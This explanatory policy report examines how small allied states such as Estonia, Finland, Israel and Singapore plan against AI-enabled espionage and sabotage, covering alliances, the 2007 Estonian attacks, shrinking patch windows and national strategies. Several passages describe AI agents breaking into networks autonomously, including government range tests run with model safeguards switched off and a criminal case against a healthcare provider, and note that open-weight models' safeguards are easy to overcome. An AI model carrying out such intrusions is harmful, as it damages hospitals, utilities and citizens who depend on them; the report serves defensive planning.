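# How small allied states plan against AI-enabled espionage and sabotage

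## The states in question and the terms used

A small allied state has few people and resources compared with its adversaries and relies partly on stronger partners for its security, by treaty or in practice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Israel and Singapore fit that description. Their citizens pay taxes, collect prescriptions, move money and, in Estonia, vote through digital systems, so a hostile state that gets into those systems can steal a lot of information or stop many services. All nine governments must now plan for attackers who use artificial intelligence (AI). They must also buy much of their AI from abroad, because none of the nine states has a frontier laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models.

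The nine states otherwise differ in size and in the threats they face. Sweden has more than seven times as many people as Estonia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Norway share a land border with Russia, while Sweden and Denmark face it across the Baltic Sea. Israel has fought open wars with Iran and with armed groups that Iran supports. Singapore has no declared enemy, but its neighbours are much larger and it is positioned between rival great powers.

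| State | People, in millions (approximate) | Formal security tie | EU member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.4 | NATO since 2004 | Yes |
| Latvia | 1.9 | NATO since 2004 | Yes |
| Lithuania | 2.9 | NATO since 2004 | Yes |
| Finland | 5.6 | NATO since 2023 | Yes |
| Sweden | 10.6 | NATO since 2024 | Yes |
| Norway | 5.6 | NATO since 1949 | No |
| Denmark | 6.0 | NATO since 1949 | Yes |
| Israel | 10 | Memoranda with the United States, no defence treaty | No |
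| Singapore | 6 | Security partnerships, no treaty ally | No |

### Three kinds of alliance

The seven Nordic and Baltic states belong to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), whose members promise in Article 5 of their treaty to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Each ally still chooses what action it thinks necessary, and it is difficult to say when a cyberattack would trigger the promise. But the promise is legally binding, and allied militaries plan and hold exercises based on it in peacetime.

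Israel has no mutual defence pact with the United States, as Masters explains in *U.S. Aid to Israel in Four Charts*, though Washington lists it as a "major non-NATO ally". The United States gives Israel military aid under ten-year memoranda of understanding. The current one pledges $38 billion for the fiscal years 2019 to 2028, with $33 billion for weapons and $5 billion for missile defence. These memoranda do not bind the parties as a treaty would, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible Changes in U.S. Military Aid to Israel* (2026). The Senate does not ratify them and Congress must still approve the money, although in the past it has mostly approved what the memoranda set out.

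The partnership goes well beyond money. *US-Israel Relations* (Sachs, 2026) lists access to advanced weapons, emergency ammunition in wartime, shared intelligence, diplomatic cover at the UN Security Council and, since October 2023, active military support. American forces helped to stop Iranian missile and drone attacks in April and October 2024. Also in 2024, the Biden administration held back a shipment of large bombs, as a patron can when only habit and interest commit it to an ally.

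Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has called for an end to the aid. In November 2026 NEWSru.co.il (2026), citing the Israeli news site Ynet, reported that a new memorandum would extend the aid by five years, to 2033, and then end it. Israel would still depend on the United States. The Congressional Research Service points out that Israel's fighter fleet is almost entirely American-made and that its missile defences rely on American help.

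Some in Washington would rather turn the relationship into a treaty. *From Partner to Ally* (2023), by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), an advocacy group, contrasts Russia's invasion of Ukraine with its reluctance to risk escalation against neighboring NATO members. That contrast concerns invasion and offers less reassurance to a planner worried about hacking, since Estonia had been in NATO for three years when attackers flooded its networks in 2007.

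Singapore has chosen to stay outside any such treaty. It is a "Major Security Cooperation Partner" of the United States and pays its own way, including for American F-35 fighters, according to Fulcrum's *Calibrating the Singapore-US Security Anchor for a New Era*. American ships and aircraft use its bases on rotation under a 1990 memorandum, and in May 2026 the two governments advanced plans to expand these rotations, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of Secretary of War Pete Hegseth's Meetings With Singaporean Prime Minister*. Singapore also belongs to the Five Power Defence Arrangements with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Malaysia, whose members agree to consult if someone attacks Malaysia or Singapore but do not promise to fight. Its defence ministry, MINDEF, holds that Singaporeans must be responsible for the country's defence, a principle it repeated in its *Written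 Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* (2026) after a member of parliament asked about changes in American strategy.

### Espionage, sabotage and the vocabulary of AI

Espionage is covertly taking information that its owner wants to keep secret. The victim's systems keep working, and the victim may never find out. Sabotage is deliberate damage or disruption, such as cutting a cable, wiping a hospital's records or making a bank's website unreachable. The two often begin the same way. An intruder who has spent a year copying files from an electricity company may already have the access needed to switch something off, so a defender who discovers the intrusion cannot always tell whether its purpose was espionage or sabotage.

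An AI-enabled attack is an act of espionage or sabotage in which an AI system did part of the work, such as writing a deceptive email in good Lithuanian or searching software for flaws. Many attacks on digital systems involve no AI. It is hard to tell the two apart afterwards, because an email that a model wrote can look exactly like one that a person wrote.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists mostly of parameters, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In training, computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the data better. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or perform a task. Compute is the processing power used for both training and inference, which in practice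 means specialised chips and the electricity to run them.

The distinction between training and inference matters to a small country because a government that could never afford to train a frontier model may still be able to run one, if someone abroad will supply the model and the chips. Training takes a vast amount of compute concentrated in one project. Inference takes little compute per question, though the total grows with use.

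### Estonia, 2007

The 2007 cyberattack on Estonia did more than any other attack to shape how small states think about these threats, though it involved no AI. In January of that year the Estonian government announced that it would move the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial, out of the centre of Tallinn. Many Estonians saw the statue as a symbol of occupation and deportation, while others, many of them Russian speakers, saw it as a tribute to the war dead. Riots broke out when excavation began on 26 April, and the next day junk traffic flooded the websites of the president, parliament, police, political parties and major news outlets.

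The technique was distributed denial of service (DDoS). An attacker infects many ordinary computers with malicious software, forming a network called a botnet, and orders them all to send requests to one website until it fails under the load. The requests are hard to filter out because each one resembles a request from a genuine visitor.

*2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, describes two waves of attacks. The first was crude and uncoordinated. The second was far more sophisticated. It began on 4 May, spread to the banks and peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany. The following day Hansabank, the country's largest bank, shut its online service for more than an hour and lost about $1 million, according to *Cyber attacks against Estonia (2007)*, a case file from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited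 cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Estonia's response team worked with its counterparts across Europe. The bluntest measure, used by both the team and the companies under attack, was to block traffic from abroad, which reduced the load but made Estonian websites unreachable from other countries. On 19 May the attacks all stopped abruptly at the same time.

It is uncertain how much harm the attacks did. NATO StratCom COE mentions estimated costs in the billions of euros, which is hard to believe for a country whose annual output was then around 16 billion. The attacks caused no physical damage. The largest ran at 90 megabits a second, about what one good household connection carries today, but that was enough to cause trouble for a national network at the time.

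Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an attack, never reached a firm answer. Estonia's foreign minister said that some of the traffic came from computers in Russian government agencies, including the president's administration, but attackers had most likely hijacked those machines too. ITPro's *DDoS attacks on Estonia "not from Kremlin"* reported at the time that the company Arbor Networks had concluded from its traffic data that the attackers were a loose federation, not directed by any one government. NATO StratCom COE reads the second wave as planned and professionally run, citing its timing and its coincidence with other Russian pressure, such as the sudden closure of rail links for supposed repairs. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president at the time, said that attacks had ended at exactly midnight because, according to his experts, somebody had paid for them only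 until then. These accounts are decent evidence that the attacks were organised and paid for, but they do not identify who paid, and CCDCOE finds no evidence that connects the Kremlin to the campaign. Russia denied any part in it and refused to help the investigation. Estonian prosecutors indicted one hacker.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Estonian denial of service incident* treats the 2007 incident as the first time a foreign actor threatened another nation's security mainly through cyber operations. NATO adopted its first cyber defence policy in January 2008, and Estonia adopted a national cyber security strategy that May. Sillero Illanes, Ramiro Troitiño and Kasper (2026) write in *Insights from the exploratory research activity on regions, dual-use and open strategic* that cyber resilience "means survival" for a small, highly digital country on Russia's border.

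### Why threats of punishment work poorly

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to attack, either by threatening to retaliate (punishment) or by making an attack unlikely to succeed (denial). *The Mice that Roar* (Griffith 2020), a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, describes four difficulties with deterrence in cyberspace. The victim has to know whom to punish, which Estonia did not. The attacker needs something comparable to lose, and a state that depends less on digital systems than its victim has less to lose. A response has to fit the offence, but the same intrusion may be a failed attack, a warning, ordinary spying or preparation for something later. Finally, an adversary must know what the defender can do, but a government that reveals a cyber weapon gives its targets the chance to fix the vulnerability the weapon relied on. This last problem also affects denial, since a defender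 who advertises its protections may help someone get round them.

Griffith does not think any of this is hopeless. A state can retaliate by means other than hacking, and some attacks are easier to trace than others. Joseph Nye and other scholars add that shared norms also restrain attackers, as does mutual dependence, because an attack then harms the attacker too. But a state that can do little to punish Russia or Iran by itself has to rely mostly on denial. Scholars disagree about whether small countries are at a disadvantage there.

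### Shelter, or the advantages of being exposed

Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, has long argued that small size is a structural weakness that states can overcome only with outside help. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, hold that small states need political, economic and societal shelter provided by larger states and international organisations. They need it to make crises less likely, to get help during them and to recover afterwards.

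The political argument is that a small state cannot field a large army or sustain a long campaign, has little territory to fall back on, and employs too few diplomats to study every issue that affects it. The economic argument is that a country with a small home market and few industries suffers more when world trade falls. By this account, Ireland, inside the EU and the euro, got help faster in the 2008 financial crisis than Iceland, which was in neither. The societal argument is that small communities produce fewer new ideas than large ones, so they depend on foreign technology and foreign universities to avoid stagnating.

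A provider of shelter may attach conditions, interfere in the smaller partner's domestic affairs or draw it into policies at odds with its own values. In *Do Small States Need ‘Alliance Shelter’?*, Thorhallsson and Bailes (2017) used the Nordic experience to consider an independent Scotland. They expected it to find shelter with NATO, the EU, the rest of Britain and the United States, with burdens that would differ from its present ones but not necessarily be lighter.

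One weakness in the theory is that Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if its benefits outweigh its costs, so their definition excludes bad bargains from the evidence. Pedersen (2023) makes a related criticism in *Small states shelter diplomacy*, arguing that it is unclear which costs shelter protects against and how useful it remains when the interests of the small state and its protector diverge. Pedersen describes the danger as a choice between entrapment, where the protector draws the small state into its own disputes, and abandonment, where the protector fails to help.

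Griffith starts from a puzzle that shelter theory does not address. Estonia, Finland, Israel and Singapore have kept appearing near the top of international cybersecurity rankings, although the United States should defend its networks far better than they do if size and money were decisive. In the 2017 cybersecurity index of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Singapore came first, the United States second and Estonia fifth.

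Griffith's explanation is that cyber defence is a "societal defense problem". The weak points are spread across society, and most of the people and equipment needed to protect them are in private companies and civilian agencies, outside the armed forces. Countries that had long feared a larger neighbour were already organised for something like this. They treated home territory as a place where conflict could happen and hostile acts short of military operations as a security matter. Citizens and companies had defence roles, the health of the economy counted as a defence concern, and somebody in government oversaw the whole. A Finnish official, speaking of the public-private partnerships that Americans were keen to set up, told Griffith: "what you call PPP, we just call Finland." The United States, protected by oceans and a very large military, had to build most of these arrangements from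 scratch.

The four countries built their defences in different ways. Finland prepared to keep functioning through a heavy attack. Israel drew on conscripts, reservists and industry to out-innovate more populous enemies. Singapore's leaders quickly adapted lessons from abroad. Estonia, which regained its independence in 1991, built its military and digital defences at the same time.

Griffith's evidence is rich, with 95 interviews and long stays in each of the five countries, but it has limits. The UN index scores laws, institutions and commitments more than performance under attack, and Griffith accepts that no single measure captures cyber defence. A statistical study by Christos Makridis and Max Smeets, which Griffith cites, supports the main point: dependence on cyberspace and a threatening neighbourhood predicted a state's score on that index, while national wealth predicted it poorly.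 The bigger problem is that all four small countries were already success stories, so the comparison cannot show how many exposed small states built similar institutions and did badly anyway. Latvia and Lithuania, which also border Russia and share much of Estonia's recent history, would have made a harder test. Griffith also does not claim that good cyber defence makes up for military weakness.

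The two accounts can be reconciled, because one mostly concerns what a small state must get from outside and the other what it can organise at home. In 2007 Estonia needed both. Its own officials and banks acted within days, and foreign response teams helped them. AI makes outside help more important, because a small state can build everything on Griffith's list with its own people, but not a frontier model or the chips to run one. Maksim Jenihhin, a professor at Tallinn University of Technology, warned in the university's *AI at the gates* (2025) that losing access to top-tier chips could stall Estonia's development, and that this dependence could very quickly become a national risk in a crisis.

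## Estimate what AI adds to espionage and sabotage

Espionage and sabotage predate AI, and the attackers who flooded Estonia's networks in 2007 did not use it. A planner therefore starts with the attacks the country already faces and estimates how AI changes them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) makes the general judgement that hostile actors will probably keep their current goals, but that AI is very likely to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale.

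Their methods are also mostly old. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) set out an Estonian doctrine for national cyber defence in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*. One of them is the director general of the country's Information System Authority. They list seven instruments that recur in long hostile campaigns, including poisoned software updates, data-wiping programs and forged recordings of officials. They write that none is new in kind, but that AI multiplies the effect of each. The purpose of such a campaign, with or without language models, is to make a country look broken to its own citizens.

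That leaves four things to estimate for each kind of attack: how fast it moves, what each attempt costs, how many targets the attacker can work on at once, and how much skill it takes.

### Speed and the exploitation window

When a software maker finds a flaw in a product, it releases a patch, an update that fixes it. The announcement also alerts attackers, so customers need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The exploitation window is the time between a flaw becoming public and attackers using it. Raieste and colleagues put the average at around two months in 2018–19 and five days by 2023. They rely on data from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, which has since published newer figures. The table combines the Mandiant figures reported in SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* and Help Net Security's *Attackers are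 handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Period | Average time to exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

The average is below zero because Mandiant counts from the day the patch comes out, and attackers sometimes use a flaw before then, which makes it a "zero-day". According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, 97 of the 138 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers are known to have used were zero-days. Attackers first used the other 41 after the patch, most likely within a month of its release and nearly always within six months.

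So the average mixes two problems that need different defences. Fast patching cannot stop an attacker who exploits a flaw a week before the patch is released, but an organisation that patches within days still avoids a good deal of harm from the other attacks. The sample also contains only flaws whose exploitation was detected, so better detection of zero-days may account for part of the change.

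Raieste and colleagues connect the collapse of the window to frontier AI, but the dates fit that explanation poorly. The average fell by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and 58 days of that fall had happened by 2023, two years before anyone disclosed a campaign in which an AI system ran much of the intrusion. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs Mandiant's consulting business, describes malicious programs that query language models while they run, but does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

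The reason the time to patch shrank matters more for the forecast than for the patching deadline, since a ministry with five days to patch has five days either way. But if attackers had cut that time to almost nothing before AI contributed much, a planner should not expect it to lengthen again, and AI may now be shortening it for the flaws that attackers used to reach late.

The newest annual average covers 2025, and the evidence from 2026 consists of single cases, warnings and counts of patches. In April, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How warned in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at STACK x Cybersecurity Conference* (Tan, 2026) that the time to patch might shrink "from days to minutes". The number of patches is rising. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, notes that large technology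 companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project, whose software runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand in one month. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, but each flaw they find leads to another update that someone has to install.

### A patching calculation

A shorter window leaves more systems exposed when attacks start. As an illustration, suppose 2,000 systems across a country's hospitals, municipalities and utilities share a flaw, and each day their owners patch 10% of those still exposed. After *d* days, 2,000 × 0.9^*d* systems remain exposed. That is about 4 systems if the window is 60 days, 1,181 if it is 5 days and 1,800 if it is 1 day.

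The same patching effort that protected nearly all systems in 2018 therefore leaves most of them exposed. To get back to about 4 exposed systems within five days, owners would have to patch 72% of the systems still unpatched every day. Few organisations could do that, because someone has to test an update before installing it on a machine that doses patients or controls a pump.

Having fewer systems that attackers can reach also reduces the number. The table compares doubling the patching rate with taking half the systems off the public internet before the flaw appears.

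| Window | Patch 10% a day | Patch 20% a day | Patch 10% a day, half the systems reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 days | 1,181 | 655 | 590 |
| 1 day | 1,800 | 1,600 | 900 |

Faster patching is a better investment than taking systems offline when the window is long. The two are about equal when the window shrinks to five days, and taking systems offline is far better at one day. Only taking systems offline helps against a zero-day, because every reachable system is exposed until a patch exists.

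The model understates the defender's exposure because it assumes that owners can eventually patch every system, while many old devices no longer receive updates. If 100 of the 2,000 systems can't be patched, 103 remain exposed after 60 days and the number never falls below 100. The model also leaves out the disruption that hurried patching can cause. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that in November 2026 American policymakers were dealing with outages that appeared to come partly from the mass patching of flaws that AI had found.

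### Cost per attempt

An exposed system is harmed only if someone attacks it, and that depends on the resources an attempt requires. Raieste and colleagues estimate that each additional attempt required months of expert work in 2018 and requires hours of compute in 2026.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, support the direction of that estimate. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. The range has stronger security controls than the one AISI used in April, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber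 test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so a customer using the public versions should not get the same results. A range is also only a simulation, so 12 successes there are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed against a network that a security team is watching. Still, $50 is so little that the attack would be worthwhile even at a much lower success rate.

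For an attacker who wants money, an attempt is worth making if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the target exceeds the cost. If an expert's work on one target costs $10,000 and succeeds one time in ten, the target has to be worth more than $100,000. If an automated attempt costs $50 and succeeds one time in a hundred, the target only has to be worth more than $5,000. (These figures are also illustrative, apart from the $50.) The automated attacker can therefore profit from targets worth a twentieth as much, even though it succeeds a tenth as often.

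Small countries may lose more from AI-enabled attacks than large ones. A municipal clinic in Latvia used to have some protection because it was small, used unusual software and worked in a language that few foreign criminals could write. Tan notes that owners of old systems with obscure code could likewise take comfort that breaking into them took rare skills. Raieste and colleagues mention phishing (deceptive messages meant to get passwords or access) tuned to local dialects.

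AI has not reduced the burden on defenders in the same way. An attacker can fail a thousand times and lose very little, but a defender's system that wrongly blocks traffic may cut off a hospital or freeze payments. Many defensive acts, such as taking a service offline, are also exercises of public authority, so they must be lawful and explainable. Raieste and colleagues write that AI for defenders "hits its ceiling" at this requirement.

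### Many targets at once

Raieste and colleagues consider parallelism the decisive change. Ten skilled operators can work on only a few targets at a time. A group that runs an AI agent, a model that uses software tools as well as producing text, can start as many copies as it can pay to run. The copies can also all attack the same software, cloud platform or payment system, on which many essential services depend.

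The limit then becomes the number of people who can respond. In Daily Baltic's *AI is making cyberattacks easier as Estonia prepares for growing threats* (2026), the information security chief of the North Estonia Regional Hospital says it faces hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks a month. Automated systems block most of them. Staff review 200 to 300 incidents a month, and about a tenth of those, or 20 to 30, require action. If attempts rose tenfold and the filters stopped the same share, staff would have 2,000 to 3,000 incidents to review each month and 200 to 300 to act on, and no Estonian hospital could hire ten times as many analysts to handle them.

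These numbers also show that the number of attempts is a poor measure of the threat. When an attempt takes almost no resources, attempts can increase enormously without causing more harm, so a planner learns more from the 20 to 30.

The burden falls hardest on systems that attackers can break into easily and owners can update only slowly, such as industrial controllers, medical devices and the old software on which much of government and banking depends. Browsers, phones and modern cloud services suffer less because their makers can test and replace the code quickly. Large distributed systems, whose flaws are easy to find in the code but hard to confirm in practice, fall in between. Raieste and colleagues warn that a strategy that treats all these systems as one problem will put effort in the wrong places.

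### Skill, and who benefits

In the Estonian account, a broader base of criminals can now do work that required an elite unit in 2018. Johnson reports a case that Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described at a conference in November 2026. An attacker told an AI agent to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina, giving it rudimentary instructions that did not mention which services to examine or how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries. CrowdStrike follows dozens of groups that increasingly leave such decisions to AI.

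Those groups do not need the strongest models. Loui said that older open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough and that their safeguards are easy to overcome. Much of the ability comes from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, records what it has tried and determines when to involve a person.

The NCSC is more cautious about how much skill these agents add. It thinks the tools they use offer no capability a typical attacker would lack. Both observations can be true, because an agent may let a beginner do what a competent criminal already could, without enabling the criminal to do anything new.

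The effect of needing less skill therefore depends on which adversary a planner in Tallinn or Singapore faces. Russia's intelligence services already have skilled people, so AI mainly saves them time. Criminals and activist groups gain abilities they did not have. Hostile states use such groups for volume and deniability, as Raieste and colleagues describe, so those states also gain indirectly.

Espionage benefits less from speed than sabotage does. Mandiant's investigations in 2025 found that criminals had become faster, while spies tried to stay unnoticed. One criminal group typically passed its access to another within 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. In cyber espionage cases, the median time before discovery was 122 days, and one piece of malware survived on network equipment for nearly 400. Spies this patient gain little from breaking in five hours sooner. They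 might gain more from a model that can read and sort large quantities of stolen Finnish or Hebrew documents, which used to require scarce linguists. This last point is an inference, and planners should record it as one.

### Four cases and the evidence for AI's part

The evidence that AI did part of the work varies widely from case to case. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed what it called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign, in which an AI system ran much of the intrusion with little human direction.

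Raieste and colleagues note that independent commentators disputed how autonomous the model had been. The dispute matters because the number of campaigns an attacker can run depends on how many operators it employs if people must steer every stage, and on compute if they need not. Raieste and colleagues reply that costs had already shifted enough to make such a campaign profitable, however autonomous this one was. The AISI results a year later make that reply more convincing, since those models worked without human help.

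Singapore's best-known recent case has no public link to AI. A group that security researchers call UNC3886 attacked the country's telecommunications infrastructure, and the government responded with Operation Cyber Guardian, which brought together defenders from several agencies and the operators. Tan described the group as an "advanced persistent threat", the usual term for a capable intruder that stays in a network for a long time. In the same speech, Tan described the growing number of adversaries and the advance of AI as separate trends. Tan cited UNC3886 as an example of the first and did not suggest that the group had used AI. A planner should record AI's role as unknown and count the case as evidence of what a skilled group can do, whether or not it used AI.

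The freezer attacks of November 2026 show how little an attacker may need. In the early hours of 2 November, somebody took control of freezers in European shops and set them to 50°C. The attack affected more than 50 stores in Belgium, a limited number in Sweden and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg (Martin 2026, *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*). Within a week, attacks had been reported in 11 countries, according to Daily Baltic, including one on a display case in a shop of the Estonian chain Selver. A similar attack in October had hit around 700 victims in France.

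No group has claimed either attack. Belgium's cyber agency did not know whether the attackers had used AI, and its spokesperson, Katrien Eggers, said it might never be possible to identify them. She also said the agency was worried about the rising number of incidents, partly because of the targeted use of AI.

The French attack could also be explained by outdated equipment. The equipment makers said afterwards that the affected controllers were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. One of the makers, Danfoss, had already reported attacks on its controllers in Russian supermarkets at the start of the invasion of Ukraine, and in 40 stores in Israel, so attackers could evidently do this before AI agents were any good at hacking. AI may have helped someone find hundreds of devices at once, but the devices were already vulnerable. One Belgian installation company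 said that its affected units, which are the 100 unpatchable systems in the calculation above, needed physical modification as well as new software.

The clearest evidence of large-scale AI use comes from the NCSC, which on 24 November reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that companies wrote to test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. Investigators can be fairly confident about AI's role in these attacks because they recognise the tools. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. The NCSC warned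 that attackers can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are noisy, so defenders can detect them, though later ones may be quieter. Neither Martin nor Johnson reports how many incidents made up the rise, so planners can't tell how large it was. Three weeks earlier, British officials had said that experts did not yet see a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements are consistent if attackers are using AI mainly on old, unfixed weaknesses and have yet to make much use of the new ones. In that case, the attacks of autumn 2026 came before the larger wave that officials fear. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according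 to its *Cyber chief* (2026).

### Physical sabotage

The refrigeration attacks were physical sabotage in the sense that food spoiled in freezers. Daily Baltic also reports that in the same week hackers reached the controls of a French cold store for blood and plasma, and that the temperature there rose far above freezing. All four variables apply to this kind of damage as they do to other hacking.

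Arson and cable damage are different because a person or a ship has to be on site. A state that wants a warehouse burned must choose the building, recruit someone, give instructions and pay. A model could help with the early steps. Writing to hundreds of possible recruits in their own languages is much like phishing, and models are good at the kind of research needed to pick a target from maps, company websites and photographs. But a recruit can burn only one building at a time, and police can arrest the recruit. So AI probably reduces the work of approaching recruits much more than it raises the number of completed acts.

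That is an inference from what models can do, and a planner should keep it apart from documented cases until police or intelligence services describe the methods used in a particular case. General statements are not enough to confirm it. The director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in May that AI was being weaponised "often just below the threshold of traditional warfare", but Futurescot quotes the remark without any example. Raieste and colleagues call AI a multiplier for all seven of their instruments, but they give no use for it in their entry on cable sabotage and energy disruption.

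Their entry does point to an effect that doesn't require AI in the sabotage itself. An attacker can pair a damaged cable with a cyberattack, and the target then has to decide whether it is facing one hostile act or several accidents. When digital attacks took a lot of work, an attacker had to plan the pairing well in advance. Now that they take little work, it can add a wave of intrusions to any cable break, even an accidental one. A small state with a handful of undersea connections and one team of investigators would struggle to sort this out quickly.

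### How estimates go wrong

One mistake is to call every incident AI-enabled. This is tempting because AI is in the news, and because an organisation looks less negligent if it lost to a frightening new technology than if it left a discontinued controller on the public internet. News coverage also encourages the mistake. A Daily Baltic report about AI making attacks easier includes the Selver freezer and French blood store incidents, although nobody quoted in it says that AI played a part in either.

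Calling an attack AI-enabled affects what governments buy. If officials believe that AI spoiled the food, they are likely to look for an AI system to defend freezers, even though replacing or disconnecting the old controllers would have stopped the attack whether or not it used AI. The label also distorts statistics, because a country that starts calling more incidents AI-enabled will appear to face a growing AI threat even if attackers have changed nothing. It may also help an attacker who wants to make the state look helpless, because an official who blames an unstoppable machine reinforces that impression.

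Waiting for proof of AI use before acting is the opposite mistake, because proof may never arrive. Investigators who spoke to Johnson see attackers writing new software for each operation, which makes it harder to identify them from the tools they leave behind. Mandiant points out that many organisations keep their logs for 90 days, so when an intruder has been inside for a year, the record of how it got in is gone. In most cases, proof would not change the immediate response anyway. For example, a hospital has to fix the same vulnerability whether a person or an AI agent exploited it.

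Proof that AI was used in an attack matters for forecasting, because planners need to know whether attacks will multiply with compute or with people. Decisions about defence can rest on other evidence, so a country should keep two records. In the first, investigators mark AI's role in each incident as confirmed, suspected or unknown, give the evidence, and keep "unknown" when the evidence doesn't settle it. In the second, they record measurable facts about every incident: the days between the flaw's disclosure and the attack, the number of organisations hit at the same time, the age of the flaw, and the hours staff spent on the incident. If the time from disclosure to attack falls and the number of organisations hit rises, the country should shorten its deadlines and take more systems offline, even if AI's role is unknown in every incident.

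## Choose a national model: the strategies of the Baltic and Nordic states, Israel and Singapore

After estimating the threat, a planner has to decide who leads the defence, what to protect first and which risks to leave to companies and allies. Governments answer these questions in a national cybersecurity strategy, a document of a few dozen pages that usually covers four to ten years. The NIS 2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to adopt one, while Israel and Singapore publish theirs by choice. The directive also requires organisations in essential sectors to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents.

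### The nine strategies side by side

For Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Israel, the table uses the documents that set up their present arrangements. These documents are older than those used for the other states. The adversaries listed for these four states come from public statements by their governments and intelligence services.

| State | Document | Main adversary | Lead body | Order of priorities | Left largely to others |
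|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Strategy 2024–2030 | Russia, later also China | Digital ministry, Information System Authority | Management, resilience of society, monitoring, international work | Rare skills, to allies |
| Latvia | Strategy 2023–2026 | Russia | Defence ministry | Governance, resilience, education | Incident response, to a university institute |
| Lithuania | Strategy of 2018 | Russia, Belarus, China | Defence ministry | Protection and cyber defence, cybercrime, security culture | Deterrence, to NATO and the United States |
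| Finland | Strategy 2024–2035 | State-sponsored groups | National Cyber Security Director, communications agency | Skills and technology, preparedness, cooperation, response | Most spending, to companies |
| Sweden | Strategy 2025–2029 | Russia, China, Iran | Signals intelligence agency | Routine security work, skills, incidents | Infrastructure, to private owners |
| Norway | Strategy of 2019 | Russia, China | National Security Authority | Companies' own protection, critical functions, skills, detection | Basic protection, to companies |
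| Denmark | Strategy 2026–2029 | Russia, among others | Resilience agency | Public-private cooperation, small firms, citizens' skills | Basic protection, to companies |
| Israel | Strategy of 2017 | Iran and groups it supports | National Cyber Directorate | Robust organisations, recovery, defence against campaigns | Tools and skills, to a domestic industry |
| Singapore | Strategy 2026 | No state named | Cyber Security Agency | Critical infrastructure, wider digital ecosystem, AI and quantum, partnerships, workforce | Technology, to large American companies |

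Estonia is the most explicit about which adversaries it expects to face. The Estonian Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030* (2024) attributes the heightened threat to Russia's war against Ukraine, and predicts that Iran, North Korea and especially China will need more attention in the longer term. The government has since drafted a new security policy. According to ERR News' *Strategy document*, the draft still names Russia as the greatest threat, notes that American interests are changing, and requires the country to manage for 30 days if an enemy cuts it off by air, land and sea.

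Other governments are less specific. The Swedish Ministry of Defence's *A New Era of Cybersecurity* (2025) names Russia, China and Iran, but describes only three kinds of attacker alongside nine other sources of trouble, most of them domestic, such as skills shortages and overlapping rules. Paananen, Soikkeli and colleagues (2024), in *Finland's Cyber Security Strategy 2024–2035*, refer mostly to "state-sponsored operators". They also warn that joining NATO may push hostile states towards cyber operations, because these are easier to deny than a conventional attack. If they are right, an ally's protection changes the form of the threat as well as reducing it.

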